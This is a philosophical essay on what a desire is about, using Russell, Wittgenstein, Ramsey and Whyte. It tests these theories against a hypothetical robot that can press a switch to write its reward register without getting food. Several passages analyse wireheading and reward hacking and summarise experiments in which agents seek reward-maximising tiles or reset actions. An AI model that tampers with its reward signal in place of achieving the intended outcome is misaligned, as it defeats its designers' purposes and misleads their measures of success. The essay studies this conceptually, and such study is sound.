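# Success semantics, desire satisfaction and wireheading: is a trained drive about the outcome or the reward signal?

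## What a desire is about, and the problem that reward signals raise

A desire is a state of mind that inclines someone to act, and it is always a desire for something. Philosophers call the state of affairs that would fulfil a desire its content, so a desire for tea and a desire for new skates differ in content. Some theories explain a desire's content by its causes and effects. On these theories, a desire is for whatever would quiet it, or for whatever the actions it produces reliably bring about. They appeal to philosophers who want to explain the mind in causal terms, because they apply to a rat or a simple machine as readily as to a person.

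Reward signals raise a problem for these theories. Animals and many artificial systems learn with the help of an internal signal that normally rises when something good has happened, but can sometimes rise even when nothing good has happened. If that rise quiets the creature's drive just as food or water would, these theories seem to imply that the drive was about the signal all along.

### Content and error

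Stating the content of a desire exactly takes some care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. She might have a cup without drinking it, or she might drink it, and either might happen soon or someday. If only drinking a cup in the near future would fulfil her desire, that is its content. The same holds for an owl that wants a vole, although the owl has no words for what it wants.

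The same thing can also fulfil desires with different contents. In Baumann's *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, a man called Stephane wants the piece of cake on the left, which comes from the last Linzer torte that the chef made the night before. Stephane may not know this, so he need not want a piece of the last Linzer torte, even though he cannot eat the piece he wants without eating a piece of that torte. A desire can therefore be for only one of two things that always go together.

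A theory of content must also leave room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that we evaluate beliefs as true or false, perceptions as veridical or illusory, and desires as satisfied or not satisfied. If the content of a belief were whatever caused it, no belief could be false. Likewise, an agent must be able to mistake something it gets for what it wanted. A man who longs to see an old friend might embrace a stranger at a railway station, thinking it is his friend. His longing stops for a moment, but he has not met his friend. A theory that counted his desire as satisfied because the longing stopped could not distinguish getting what one wants from only seeming to.

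### Fulfilment, quenching and reinforcement

People use the word "satisfaction" for several things at once, which hides this difference. Shaw's *Desire and Satisfaction* (2019) distinguishes a desire whose content is true (the wanted state of affairs obtains) from a desire that ends normally, as hunger does through eating. Someone with an insatiable desire to eat may be eating, so that the content is true, yet no amount of food will end the desire. A pill that erases the desire to eat satisfies it in neither sense. Baumann similarly distinguishes between a desire's fulfilment, its satisfaction and its mere cessation.

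For reward signals, a slightly different division is more useful. A desire is fulfilled when what is desired comes about, whether or not the agent notices. A desire or drive is quenched when it stops moving the agent, whatever the cause. A behaviour is reinforced when an event it led to makes it more likely the next time the same drive is active.

Baumann's character Annie, who wants a ham sandwich, can illustrate the differences between fulfilling a desire, quenching it and reinforcing the behaviour it prompts. She may eat the ham sandwich and still be hungry, or eat a cheese sandwich and find that it suits her better than ham would have. Suppose a shop assistant gives her cheese by mistake and she never notices. Her appetite goes, and the next day she returns to the shop when she is hungry. The cheese quenched her desire and reinforced the trip, but it did not fulfil the desire. If she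 gets ham and it makes her ill, her desire is fulfilled and quenched, but she will avoid that shop in future. Bad news on the way there would quench the desire without fulfilling it or reinforcing the trip. If the shop has sold out but the assistant is good company, Annie may well go back when she is next hungry, though her desire was neither fulfilled nor quenched.

### The register agent and wireheading

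A hypothetical small robot lives in a building with several rooms and has a single drive. A drive is a state that moves an agent to act until something quiets it, and it may fall short of a full desire. The robot's drive turns on at the start of each trial and turns off when a register, one cell in its memory, holds a 1. While the drive is on, the robot moves about and tries things. Throughout training, the register held a 1 exactly when food arrived, because a sensor in the food tray wrote a 1 to it whenever the tray delivered food, and nothing else did.

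The register can also serve as the robot's teacher. In reinforcement learning, as Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes it, a system produces an output and then receives an observation of the new state of its environment together with a number, the reward. It learns a policy, that is, a way of choosing actions, that makes the expected total of these numbers as large as possible. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in state s. After each action the method moves this estimate in the direction of

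r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Credit for a reward thus travels back along the chain of actions that led to it, so that the robot comes to value the corridor because it leads to the door, and the door because it leads to the tray. For the register agent, r is the number in the register. Food appears nowhere in the formula. It can affect learning only by way of the register, or by way of what the robot's sensors detect about the next state.

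Butlin argues that systems that learn this way are, in a minimal sense, agents with goals, since they come to produce outputs because of what those outputs contribute to later reward. On this account, they remain agents even after engineers stop the learning and fix the policy. This applies to the register agent after training, when the register still quenches its drive but no longer reinforces anything.

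Now suppose a switch on the wall writes a 1 to the register. The robot presses it, and the drive turns off, but no food arrives. This is wireheading, which means getting the reward signal without the outcome it was set up to track. Here the signal is the number in the register and the outcome is the delivery of food. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, illustrates wireheading with a counter in the agent's head that measures its satisfaction. Something raises the counter directly while the agent's goals remain unachieved. The name comes from experiments with electrodes in rats' brains.

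Some researchers define wireheading more narrowly. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, reserve the word for agents that corrupt their own internal structure, such as a cleaning robot that finds the memory address of its reward and edits it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as tampering with the measurement of reward and distinguishes it from other reward hacking, where the measurement works as designed but captures the designer's purpose badly. If the tray's sensor responds to weight, dropping a pebble on it would be ordinary reward hacking, while rewriting the register would be wireheading. The distinction matters to an engineer, who has to repair a different part in each case. It matters much less for the question of content, since the drive switches off without food either way,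 and the broad definition covers both.

Neither kind of case is purely hypothetical. Majha and colleagues placed simulated agents in a small grid of tiles, one of which replaced the agent's reward with roughly the largest number the software could hold, about 10^16. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to that tile. But these agents were built to maximise reward, so the result doesn't settle whether a trained drive is a drive for reward.

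*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studies agents that more closely resemble the register agent. They had three needs (to explore, to grasp objects and to open doors), which grew over time and fell when the right events occurred. Their reward was the decrease in total drive, the sum of the squares of the needs. Their task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When they also had an action that set all the needs to zero, they learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

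The experiment doesn't show that these agents wanted the reset, since their choices stayed close to random. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and no episode could yield more relief than that. On every layout Metoyer checked, some way of solving the task earned more in total than any way of not solving it, and the best course found was to press the reset once or twice and then solve the task. Metoyer therefore blames the learning algorithm, not the reward. The experiment does provide a working example of a signal that reduces a drive at least as much as the proper events do, since picking up the key relieves one need and the reset relieves all three.

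### The argument

The trouble that the register agent makes for causal theories of desire can be put in three steps.

1. A drive is about what quenches it.
2. The reward signal quenches the drive as fully as the outcome does.
3. So the drive is about the reward signal.

Step (1) has had serious defenders, and Bertrand Russell held a similar theory of desire. Something like it is also useful to success semantics, the theory that a belief's truth condition is whatever would make the actions based on it fulfil the agent's desires. Success semantics explains beliefs through desires, so it cannot also explain all desires through beliefs. The register agent is built so that step (2) is true of it.

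Even so, (3) does not follow. Food quenched the robot's drive on every trial in training, and it did so by way of the register, much as bread quenches hunger by way of the stomach. If a drive is about what quenches it, there is as much reason to think the drive is about food as to think it is about the register. (1) and (2) support an either-or reading, on which the drive is about food or a 1 in the register, whichever occurs. The other two candidates are the outcome reading, on which the drive is about food, and the signal reading, on which it is about the register. All three agree about every trial in training and disagree afterwards, as the following table shows.

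| What happens | Does the drive go off? | Outcome reading | Signal reading | Either-or reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food arrives and the register reads 1 | Yes | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| The switch sets the register to 1, and no food arrives | Yes | Not fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| Food arrives, but the sensor is dead and the register reads 0 | No | Fulfilled | Not fulfilled | Fulfilled |

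The signal reading needs a further principle, for example that a drive is about whatever is common to every case in which it is quenched. Food is missing from the switch case, whereas the register reads 1 every time the drive is quenched. One could build this principle into (1) by saying that a drive is about the condition under which it is quenched, and only that condition, but this claim is much stronger than (1) and needs its own defence. The register is not the only common factor either. Presumably some circuit between the register and the end of the drive turns the drive off, and it too is active every time. If the common factor closest to the quenching fixes the content, then the robot's drive is about that circuit, or even about its own ending, and the same is true of every other drive. A defender of the signal reading must explain why the search for a common factor stops at the register.

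The either-or reading raises a problem similar to the disjunction problem in the theory of belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses. Suppose that dogs and blows to the head both cause a certain mental symbol to occur in someone's head. The problem is to explain why the symbol means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". If it had the disjunctive meaning, someone who had just been hit on the head and thought that a dog was present would not be mistaken. Similarly, the robot that presses the switch gets what its drive was for on both the either-or reading and the signal reading, so wireheading counts as going wrong only on the outcome reading.

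According to the reward hypothesis of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as the maximisation of a received signal, summed over time. This is a claim about how to represent goals, so it does not establish the signal reading. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis (2022)* examines it both for goals that are the agent's own desires and for goals that belong to the agent's designer. The register could represent what the designer wanted, food deliveries, and leave open what the robot's drive is about. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself and acquires a meaning only through something else, which in their account is a set of preferences over ways of behaving. This does not settle the matter for the register agent, because no way of behaving that was open to it in training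 led to a 1 without food. Any ranking of those ways of behaving therefore fits a preference for food and a preference for the register equally well.

### Where the argument can be resisted

Someone who wants to keep the outcome reading can deny step (1) and say that a desire gets its content from something else, such as how the agent represents the wanted state of affairs. Shaw warns against assuming that whatever ends a desire is what the desire was for.

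A milder response is to amend step (1) so that only some quenchings count. Shaw's idea of normal termination suggests counting only those that are normal in the biological rather than the statistical sense. For example, a desire to eat ends normally when food ends it through the body's mechanisms of satiation. A second amendment, central to J. T. Whyte's account of basic desires (desires whose content is fixed without appeal to the contents of beliefs), counts only quenchings that also reinforce the behaviour that led to them. A third would count only what quenched the drive while selection or training was shaping it.

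Step (2) can be denied for any agent more complicated than the robot. Human satiation includes a feeling of fullness and changes in attention and the senses. A signal that triggered only one of these components might relieve hunger less fully than a meal, or for a shorter time.

Finally, one can accept the conclusion for simple drives but reject it for desires proper. Baumann observes that a theory which defines desires by what satisfies them brings them close to drives, and that non-human animals certainly have desires in that sense. The register agent's drive may then be about the register, while Annie's desire is still for ham. But it is hard to say where the line between drives and desires falls, and on which side to put a robot that also keeps a map of where the food is.

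## The punch in the stomach and Russell's theory of desire

The claim that a drive is about whatever quenches it is close to the theory of desire in the third lecture of Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). Russell thought that discomfort and action come first, and that the idea of what one wants comes later and is often mistaken. He was arguing against the view that a desire is an attitude towards something the agent imagines, and that discomfort and action follow the image. On that view, someone who hopes for rain and someone who expects it both have an image of rain in mind, and differ only in their attitude to it.

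Two kinds of evidence led Russell to this theory. The first came from psychoanalysts, who had described patients who claimed to have one aim but acted in ways that brought about another. In Russell's own example, people who hate someone feel an impulse to hurt him and come to believe that punishment will reform him, which lets them act on the impulse while thinking that they mean well. The second came from animals. We can tell that a dog is hungry by watching what it does, so its desire must be something that shows in its actions. Najjar, in *Russell's criticisms of "the common-sense view of desire"*, doubts that ordinary opinion is as naive as Russell made out, since most people would admit that they sometimes guess wrongly about what they want.

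### Discomfort, behaviour and quiescence

A hungry animal is restless and searches places where it has often found food. When it comes near food it hurries to it and eats, and if there was enough it may lie down and sleep. Russell calls such a sequence a behaviour-cycle, which he defines as a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until the result occurs, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts it. The "purpose" of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally in a period of temporary rest. The animal desires that purpose while the cycle lasts.

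A discomfort starts the cycle. Russell leaves open whether discomfort has a distinctive feel and defines it by its effects. A sensation or other mental occurrence is uncomfortable if it stimulates movements that tend to produce a change that ends it. A pleasant occurrence stimulates no movement, or only movement that tends to prolong it. Desire at its simplest is "a push, not a pull". A hungry animal need not picture food, just as a bird building its first nest need not foresee the chicks.

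It follows that we can be wrong about our own desires. For Russell, a desire is conscious when a true belief about its purpose accompanies it, but our beliefs about a desire's purpose may well be false, because "only experience can show what causes a discomfort to cease". People learn what they want as they would learn what a stranger wants, by watching what they do and what quiets them. They are seldom wrong about hunger, since everyone has eaten before. But a man whose lover has left him, and who is too vain to admit that he wants revenge, may decide that he wants to travel round the world. He doesn't enjoy the trip until he hears that someone has now left her.

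The register agent fits this account well. Strictly, Russell would not have counted a robot, because he required movements that depend on the special properties of nervous tissue, but his definition of purpose does not use that restriction. On a training trial, the definition does not settle whether the food or the 1 ended the cycle, but when the robot presses the switch, food cannot have ended it. Since the purpose of each cycle is whatever ended it, the robot can be interrupted but cannot get the wrong thing.

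Russell did consider something like wireheading in people. We want universal admiration and cannot have it, but we can get a considerable part of the satisfaction by believing that we have it. He calls this a desire for beliefs as opposed to a desire for facts, and he holds that satisfying it never wholly removes the original discomfort. Because some discomfort remains, he can say that the original desire was for admiration. But if the belief quieted a person as fully as admiration would, Russell would have no ground for saying that the desire was for admiration and not for the belief. The robot's register does quiet the robot as fully as the real outcome would.

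### The punch and the pear

Ludwig Wittgenstein tried to refute the kind of theory of desire that Russell held by drawing out one of its consequences. If a man wants to eat an apple, and someone punches him in the stomach so that he loses his appetite, then on such a theory the punch was what he originally wanted. Wittgenstein does not name his target, but Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, thinks there is little doubt that it was Russell. Griffin cites page 64 of the English edition of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Remarks* (1975) for the example, while Baumann's footnote credits it to the *Philosophical Investigations*.

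Oddly, Russell himself had made almost the same objection to the philosopher William James in 1913. James held, roughly, that his idea of his dog amounts to knowledge if it leads him by stages to the sight and sound of the dog. Russell imagined setting out to look for his dog in the next street and accidentally falling into a coal-cellar that the dog had also fallen into. He finds the dog, but he did not know where it was. Griffin changes the story so that the dog is somewhere else. The fall still ends the search, so on Russell's later theory he must have wanted to fall into the cellar.

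In the *Blue Book* (pages 21–22 of *The Blue and Brown Books*), Wittgenstein gives a less dramatic example, this time citing Russell. People say things like "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me". On Russell's use of "wishing" this makes no sense, because if the pear ended the restlessness, the wish was for a pear. Like Annie's cheese sandwich, the pear quenches the wish without fulfilling it.

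The pear is a harder case for Russell than the punch. Hardly anyone would call a punch satisfying, so he might hope to exclude it by saying more about how a cycle has to end. But the pear removes the appetite just as an apple would have, because a hungry person looked for fruit and ate some. It is hard to think of a rule about how cycles end that would exclude the pear without mentioning apples. The robot's switch is more like the pear than the punch, since it turns the drive off in the usual way, through the register.

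### Accidents, interruptions and tendencies

Russell's definition allows for accidents, and he would presumably have called the punch one. By an accident he meant purely physical laws intervening to cause mechanical movements. His example is an animal that falls off a cliff, struggles in the air and lies still at the bottom. Russell says the animal did not desire the ground, partly because the fall is obviously mechanical and partly because an animal that survives a fall tends not to repeat it.

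Griffin rejects both reasons. Physical laws are at work in everything an animal does. A bungee jumper who jumps on purpose falls just as a dead body would, and a man who lets a bottle slip may move exactly as he would if he dropped it deliberately. Repetition is not a reliable sign of desire either, because a stunned animal may get up and fall again several times without wanting to, while a mountaineer who wants to be the first to climb a peak can do so only once. We usually recognise accidents because we already know what the agent wanted, but Russell needed to identify the accidents first to work out the desire.

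Interruption by another behaviour-cycle causes more trouble. Anthony Kenny, in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), argued that this clause makes Russell's definition "wholly unusable". Griffin's example is someone who goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none and eats an apple. This could be one complete apple-seeking cycle, or a banana-seeking cycle interrupted by an apple-seeking one, and the movements look the same either way. Kenny inferred an infinite regress, since to identify the first cycle we must know whether a second interrupted it, which requires identifying the second, and so on. Griffin thinks this goes too far, because we need only know where the second cycle begins, not what it is for. But he doubts that Russell can tell us even where it begins. Animals often rest halfway through a long pursuit, and a busy animal may pass from one pursuit to the next without resting,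 so quiescence is a poor guide to where a cycle ends.

If discomfort marked the boundary between one desire and the next, one feeling would have to give way to another when a banana-seeker became an apple-seeker. Kenny pointed out that we would then have to be able to tell from the feeling itself what it was a desire for. Griffin finds this incredible, especially in a theory that began from the observation that people misread their own desires.

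Russell also wrote that the movements in a cycle *tend* to cause its result, and Griffin builds a statistical version of the theory from this. The purpose of a cycle becomes the result that cycles of its kind tend to end in, and looking for apples does not tend to end in a punch. But this is circular, because we have to pick out the cases of apple-seeking to find out how they tend to end, and Russell can pick them out only by how they tend to end. The statistical version also implies that an incompetent police force that seldom catches anyone desires the criminals' escape. And since every attempt to build a perpetual motion machine has failed, no selection of cases could make such a machine the purpose of those attempts.

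The circularity does not affect the register agent, because its drive is a state that switches on and off, and an engineer could count the trials without knowing what the drive is for. The statistical version therefore does apply to the robot, but the result depends on which trials one counts. Suppose that 1,000 training trials ended with food and a 1 in the register, and that the robot then found the switch and pressed it on each of the next 3,000 trials. In training, food and the 1 were equally frequent. Over all 4,000 trials, the 1 was present every time and food only a quarter of the time. If the later trials count, the drive stops being for food merely because the robot has got into the habit of pressing the switch. Russell's theory gives no reason to stop counting at the end of training.

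### Baumann's repair

Baumann accepts that Russell's conception of satisfaction is too broad, but thinks it can be repaired. He proposes that satisfaction is a special case of cessation, in which behaviour initiated by the organism's discomfort brings it pleasure or relieves the discomfort. Someone who gives up hope of getting spaghetti carbonara today may stop wanting it, but giving up has not satisfied the desire. The punch doesn't satisfy the hungry man's desire either, since it gives him no pleasure and he did nothing to bring it about.

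The causal requirement deals with cases in which the relief is real but has nothing to do with the agent's efforts. In Baumann's example, someone secretly puts a happy-making substance in a person's coffee, and the person drinks it and becomes very happy. A falling branch might likewise scratch an itchy elbow. The pleasure or relief is genuine, but no behaviour that the discomfort prompted produced it. (Whyte's requirement that the relief reinforce the behaviour is another way to exclude the punch.)

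Neither condition is quite strong enough. Suppose the hungry man climbs into an orchard for an apple and the owner punches him there. His hunger caused the climb, the climb caused the punch, and the punch ended his hunger. This meets the causal condition, so the case can be excluded only by claiming that he was not relieved. But he has lost one discomfort, though he has gained a worse one. The coffee example has a similar variant, in which a man goes to a café because he is gloomy and someone there happens to spike his drink.

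We could add that the behaviour must cause the relief in the right way, but Baumann doubts that a behaviourist can explain what the right way is. He cites an example like Donald Davidson's, in which a climber wants to kill his companion and the thought makes him so nervous that he loses his grip on the rope. His desire caused the death, yet he did not kill on purpose. If "the right way" means that the agent acted in order to get the result, the theory assumes what it set out to explain.

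The repair fails more simply for the register agent, because when the robot presses the switch, the drive causes the behaviour that brings relief. Baumann describes a similar human case, in which a person pulls unhappy faces so that a companion will put happy-makers in the coffee. He says this is "a different story" from coffee that someone spikes unasked.

| Event | Does the appetite or drive end? | Does the agent's own drive-caused behaviour bring relief? | Satisfaction, after the repair? |
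|---|---|---|---|
| A hungry man finds an apple and eats it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He finds only a pear and eats that | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger punches him | Yes | No | No |
| Someone secretly spikes an unhappy man's coffee | Yes | No | No |
| The man pulls faces until a friend spikes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer writes a 1 to the robot's register | Yes | No | No |
| The robot presses the switch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

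The last two rows show how far the repair is from the outcome reading. No food arrives in either case, so the outcome reading counts both as failures. The repair distinguishes them by who produced the 1, so a robot would count as having got what it wanted if it tampered with its own register, but not if an engineer did.

A critic might reply that the robot feels no relief and so never meets the first condition. But then food does not satisfy the drive either, so the reply does not support the claim that the drive was for food. In any case, Russell's own definition of pleasure is met if the state in which the cycle ends prompts no further movement.

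### Desires that specify their own fulfilment

Wittgenstein holds instead that a desire and its content are internally related, meaning that the connection is logical and not something experience could reveal. He writes, figuratively, that a wish "seems already to know what will or would satisfy it". A desire for an apple is by definition one that getting an apple fulfils, so nobody has to wait to find out whether an apple will fulfil it.

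This explains the pear case, since the man wanted an apple and made do with a pear. It also explains how a wish that is never fulfilled can have a definite content. Wittgenstein adds in the *Blue Book* that if "wanting an apple" and "wanting a banana" were names for two kinds of discomfort, learning what one meant would not help us understand the other. But anyone who understands "wanting an apple" and knows what a banana is also understands "wanting a banana".

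Baumann finds two further advantages. Annie's desire for a ham sandwich and her belief that the shop next door sells them give her a reason to go there, and the two states fit together through their contents. Also, going to the theatre doesn't show whether the staging or the quality of the writing draws someone, though these are different things to want.

Baumann nevertheless keeps a weaker form of Russell's link between desire and satisfaction. It is very odd to say "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me", and he concludes that a rational person who believes she wants something also believes that getting it would be satisfying in some way. What satisfies us is then a guide to what we want but doesn't determine it. However, this link depends on a person's beliefs about her own desires, and a simple drive involves no such beliefs.

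It is a matter of logic that food fulfils a desire for food and that a 1 in the register fulfils a desire for a 1 in the register. This internal relation does not settle which of these desires the robot has, if it has either, and Baumann acknowledges that Wittgenstein offers no alternative account to answer that question. A causal theorist can accept everything Wittgenstein says about the relation between a desire and its fulfilment, and still hold that causes determine which desire a creature has. Wittgenstein's examples refute Russell's choice of cause, the event that ends the behaviour, but they do not show that every other choice must fail.

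We can often ask people what they want, and Baumann suggests that desires in Wittgenstein's sense may even require mastery of a language. If so, the robot's drive has no content in that sense, and when the robot presses the switch it neither gets what it wants nor fails to. This avoids the signal reading but also gives up the outcome reading. It would also mean that an owl hunting a vole has not missed what it wanted when it pounces on a leaf. Baumann mentions that Russell's theory might do better as an account of basic drives alone, but sets this aside as too restricted to be interesting. For owls and robots, basic drives are the interesting case, and on Russell's theory, pressing the switch still satisfies the robot's drive.

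Perhaps a creature without words can specify what it wants by other means, such as an image. Griffin considers adding images to Russell's theory, so that an image of something absent starts the behaviour and the presence of the thing ends it. He objects that a man with an image of a policeman may hide in shadows and drive through red lights until a real policeman appears, though he did not want to be arrested. Griffin also doubts that anyone knows how to explain what makes an image represent something.

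The same doubt arises if we give the robot a map with a mark on it and have it head for the mark whenever the drive is on. The mark might stand for the place where food is, but throughout training it would have been just as accurate if it stood for the place where the register gets its 1.

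## Ramsey's chicken and content fixed by successful action

Russell took the content of a desire to be the event that ends the behaviour it causes. Another approach is to define the content as what the behaviour would achieve if the agent's beliefs were true. This idea grew out of a remark about belief that the philosopher Frank Ramsey made in his half of a symposium, Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927).

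Ramsey observed that we can say a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous, and mean only that it leaves such caterpillars alone because of unpleasant experiences with them. He suggested that for beliefs of this kind the pragmatists, who explain truth by usefulness, might be right. The chicken's actions are useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. Leaving them alone saves the chicken from illness if they are poisonous, but otherwise the chicken just misses a meal. Any actions that are useful if and only if p might then count as a belief that p. Ramsey did not build a general theory on this, because he wanted to write about the beliefs that people express in words.

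Calling an action useful assumes something about what the chicken wants. Suppose that some caterpillars taste foul but do no harm. Avoiding them is useful to a chicken that wants to escape foul tastes, but a chicken that only wants to stay healthy wastes food by avoiding them. The same behaviour could therefore amount to a belief that the caterpillars taste foul or a belief that they are poisonous, and we must already know what the chicken wants to work out which. Ramsey's mention of unpleasant experiences fits both.

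### Whyte's two principles

In 1990, J. T. Whyte turned Ramsey's remark into a general theory by replacing usefulness with the fulfilment of desires, and the chicken's one habit with every action that a belief might help to cause. On his principle, a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee, for any desire, that the action the belief and the desire together cause will fulfil the desire. The principle covers any desire because the same belief can lead to different actions. A farmer who thinks the caterpillars are poisonous may clear them from the yard to protect his hens, or collect them to kill rats. These actions have little in common except that both succeed if the caterpillars are poisonous.

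An action usually depends on several beliefs. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, gives the example of a person who believes that the shop near his home is a bakery. When he wants bread, he goes there because of this belief together with beliefs about the opening hours, the price of bread and the money he has. When he wants a bread recipe, the same belief combines with the belief that a friend works there, and he calls the friend. Whyte first assigns a truth condition to each whole set of beliefs. He then takes the truth condition of a single belief to be what the conditions of all the sets containing it have in common, which here is that the shop is a bakery. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, describes this as solving simultaneous equations.

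The principle allows for false beliefs. In another of Shojaeenejad's examples, someone mistakes a cat for a dog on a dark night and puts out dog food to please it. This would have worked if the animal had been a dog, so the person believes it is a dog, and that belief is false.

In Whyte's matching principle for desires (1991), a desire's content is whatever would be sure to result from any action the desire causes, if the beliefs behind the action were true. Annie eats a cheese sandwich because she believes it is ham. If she were right she would be eating ham, so ham is what she wanted, even though the cheese quenched her appetite. A man who goes to the fruit bowl because he believes there is an apple in it would get an apple if he were right, so he did not want the punch that took away his appetite. The principle also covers desires that nothing could quench in the normal way. *Whyte on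 desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler 2006) mentions the desire to be cremated and the desire that one's distant descendants should prosper, which come true only after the person who had them is dead.

A harder case is a man who wants an apple, sees that there is only a pear, and eats it instead. He acts on true beliefs, and the result is that he eats a pear. A follower of Whyte could reply that a broader desire for fruit caused him to eat it. But then we need a way to tell the desire for fruit from the desire for an apple without already knowing what each is a desire for.

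### The circle

Whyte's principle for beliefs relies on the contents of desires, and his principle for desires relies on the contents of beliefs, so together they don't explain how beliefs or desires get their content.

One response to the circle is to define all the states at once by their places in a single network, as one might define a lock and a key by how they work together. Shojaeenejad replies that the network establishes only that there are two kinds of states, and that they produce behaviour that gives states of one kind a certain property when states of the other kind have another property. It doesn't establish which property is truth and which is fulfilment. Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel argue that the circle is harmless as long as we have independent evidence for attributing either the beliefs or the desires. Shojaeenejad objects that this turns the theory into a rule for finding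 out what people think, whereas Whyte wanted to explain what it is for a state to have content.

Whyte agreed that the two principles were not enough. He meant to start from basic desires, whose contents depend only on quenching and reinforcement. The principle for beliefs would then fix the contents of the beliefs that work together with these desires, the principle for desires would use those beliefs to fix the contents of further desires, and so on.

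Chandler argues that this cannot work even if the contents of the basic desires are settled. Suppose we know that Annie's hunger is for food, and we want to know the content of her belief about the shop next door. If she acts on this belief only when she is hungry, we can work out its truth condition, but the belief serves no other desire whose content it could help us work out. If she also acts on it when she wants to cheer up a friend by buying him lunch, we cannot yet work out its truth condition. Whyte's principle requires a condition that would guarantee the fulfilment of *any* desire that the belief serves, and we don't yet know what her desire concerning the friend is for.

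Chandler's argument refutes only a procedure that settles one state at a time. The basic desires and the two principles might still fix all the other contents together, just as several equations may have a single solution though none of them can be solved alone. But Whyte would have to show that there is only one solution. Shojaeenejad instead works in levels. The simplest beliefs get their content only from the simplest desires, the next level of desires gets its content from those beliefs, and so on. This avoids Chandler's argument by giving up "any desire" at the bottom level, where beliefs can be only as precise as the desires that give them content. If hunger alone determined what Annie believes about the shop, she would believe that it is a place to get food, and nothing about ham.

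The register agent has only one drive, so Chandler's problem about spreading content to other desires does not arise. But it also has no other desires that could help determine what its beliefs are about.

### What the robot's actions bring about

To apply Whyte's principles to the robot, we have to give it something like beliefs. Suppose its food now comes in closed boxes, each with the same kind of tray and sensor as before, so that opening a full box delivers food and writes a 1 to the register. The robot keeps a record of the boxes. One entry, B, makes it go to the left-hand box and open it whenever the drive is on. The natural reading of B is "there is food in the left-hand box".

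If B is true, opening the box brings food and a 1. It also lifts the lid, uses some of the robot's battery and makes the box lighter. Similarly, when Annie buys her sandwich, she also gets a receipt. Chandler remarks in a footnote that if true beliefs are enough to bring about what we want, they are surely enough, at least sometimes, to bring about much else that we don't care about.

The words "any action" in the principle remove some of these extras. Annie could make a ham sandwich at home and get no receipt, and the robot might find food in a box without a lid. But food and the 1 came together in every successful action during training, so this method cannot separate them. Taken literally, the principle makes the content of the drive food *and* a 1 in the register, which matches none of the three readings.

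Asking what the truth of B would guarantee in unusual conditions does not separate the two readings of the drive, because the answer depends on what B means. If B means that there is food in the left-hand box, it can be true when the box's sensor is dead, and opening the box will then bring food but no 1. If B means that opening the box will write a 1, it can be true when the tray holds only a pebble that sets off the sensor, and opening the box will then bring a 1 but no food. The first meaning supports the outcome reading of the drive and the second supports the reward-signal reading, so the argument is circular again.

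### When the robot presses the switch

Now suppose the robot finds the switch on the wall, and its record gains an entry that makes it press the switch whenever the drive is on. Pressing the switch brings a 1 but no food, while opening a full box brings both. If the content of the drive is what results from every action it causes when the beliefs behind the action are true, the content is now a 1 in the register. A single press based on a true belief is enough to change the content, whereas the frequency of the presses mattered on the statistical version of Russell's theory.

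A defender of the outcome reading can deny that it does. Perhaps the new entry means "pressing the switch delivers food", and is false. If it were true, pressing would bring food, so the drive is still for food and the robot has made a mistake. This answer works well in some human cases. Shojaeenejad describes a person who sends money to a fraudulent investment service and sees the numbers on the screen go up. This quiets the person's desire for more money, at least for a while, and encourages them to send more. But the investor believes that the numbers show real gains, and if that were true, the investor would be richer. So the desire was for money, even though the numbers quenched it and reinforced the behaviour.

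The investor would stop sending money on learning of the fraud. Whether the robot is like the investor depends on what it does with similar information. Suppose that it has a camera and stops opening any box it has seen to be empty, but keeps pressing the switch even when it can see that the floor is empty. To call this a mistake about food, we would have to say that the robot corrects such mistakes everywhere except at the switch. The robot is more like the man who eats the pear knowing that it is a pear. By stipulation it has only one drive, so the defender can't say that a separate drive for the 1 makes it press the switch.

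A defender of the signal reading has to explain away the dead sensor in a similar way. When the robot opens a full box with a dead sensor, it gets food but no 1, so the 1 no longer results from every action either. The defender must say that B was false this time because it meant that opening the box would write a 1. This is more plausible than calling the switch press a mistake, because the drive stays on and the robot keeps searching after it opens the box, whereas it stops after it presses the switch. But that reason comes from what quenches the drive, not from Whyte's principle for desires.

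The result also depends on the robot pressing the switch while correctly informed. If an agent left the switch alone because it foresaw that pressing it would bring no food, the same principle would support the outcome reading.

### What the robot believes if its drive is for the signal

If the drive is about the register, Whyte's principle for beliefs makes B's truth condition whatever guarantees that opening the left-hand box brings a 1. Food in the box is neither sufficient for this, since the sensor may be dead, nor necessary, since a pebble may set the sensor off. So B must mean "opening the box yields a 1" rather than "there is food in the box". On the either-or reading of the drive, B means "opening the box yields food or a 1".

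| State of the left-hand box | B on the outcome reading | B on the signal reading | B on the either-or reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, and the sensor works | True | True | True |
| Empty, and the sensor works | False | False | False |
| Holds only a pebble, which sets off the sensor | False | True | True |
| Full, but the sensor is dead | True | False | True |

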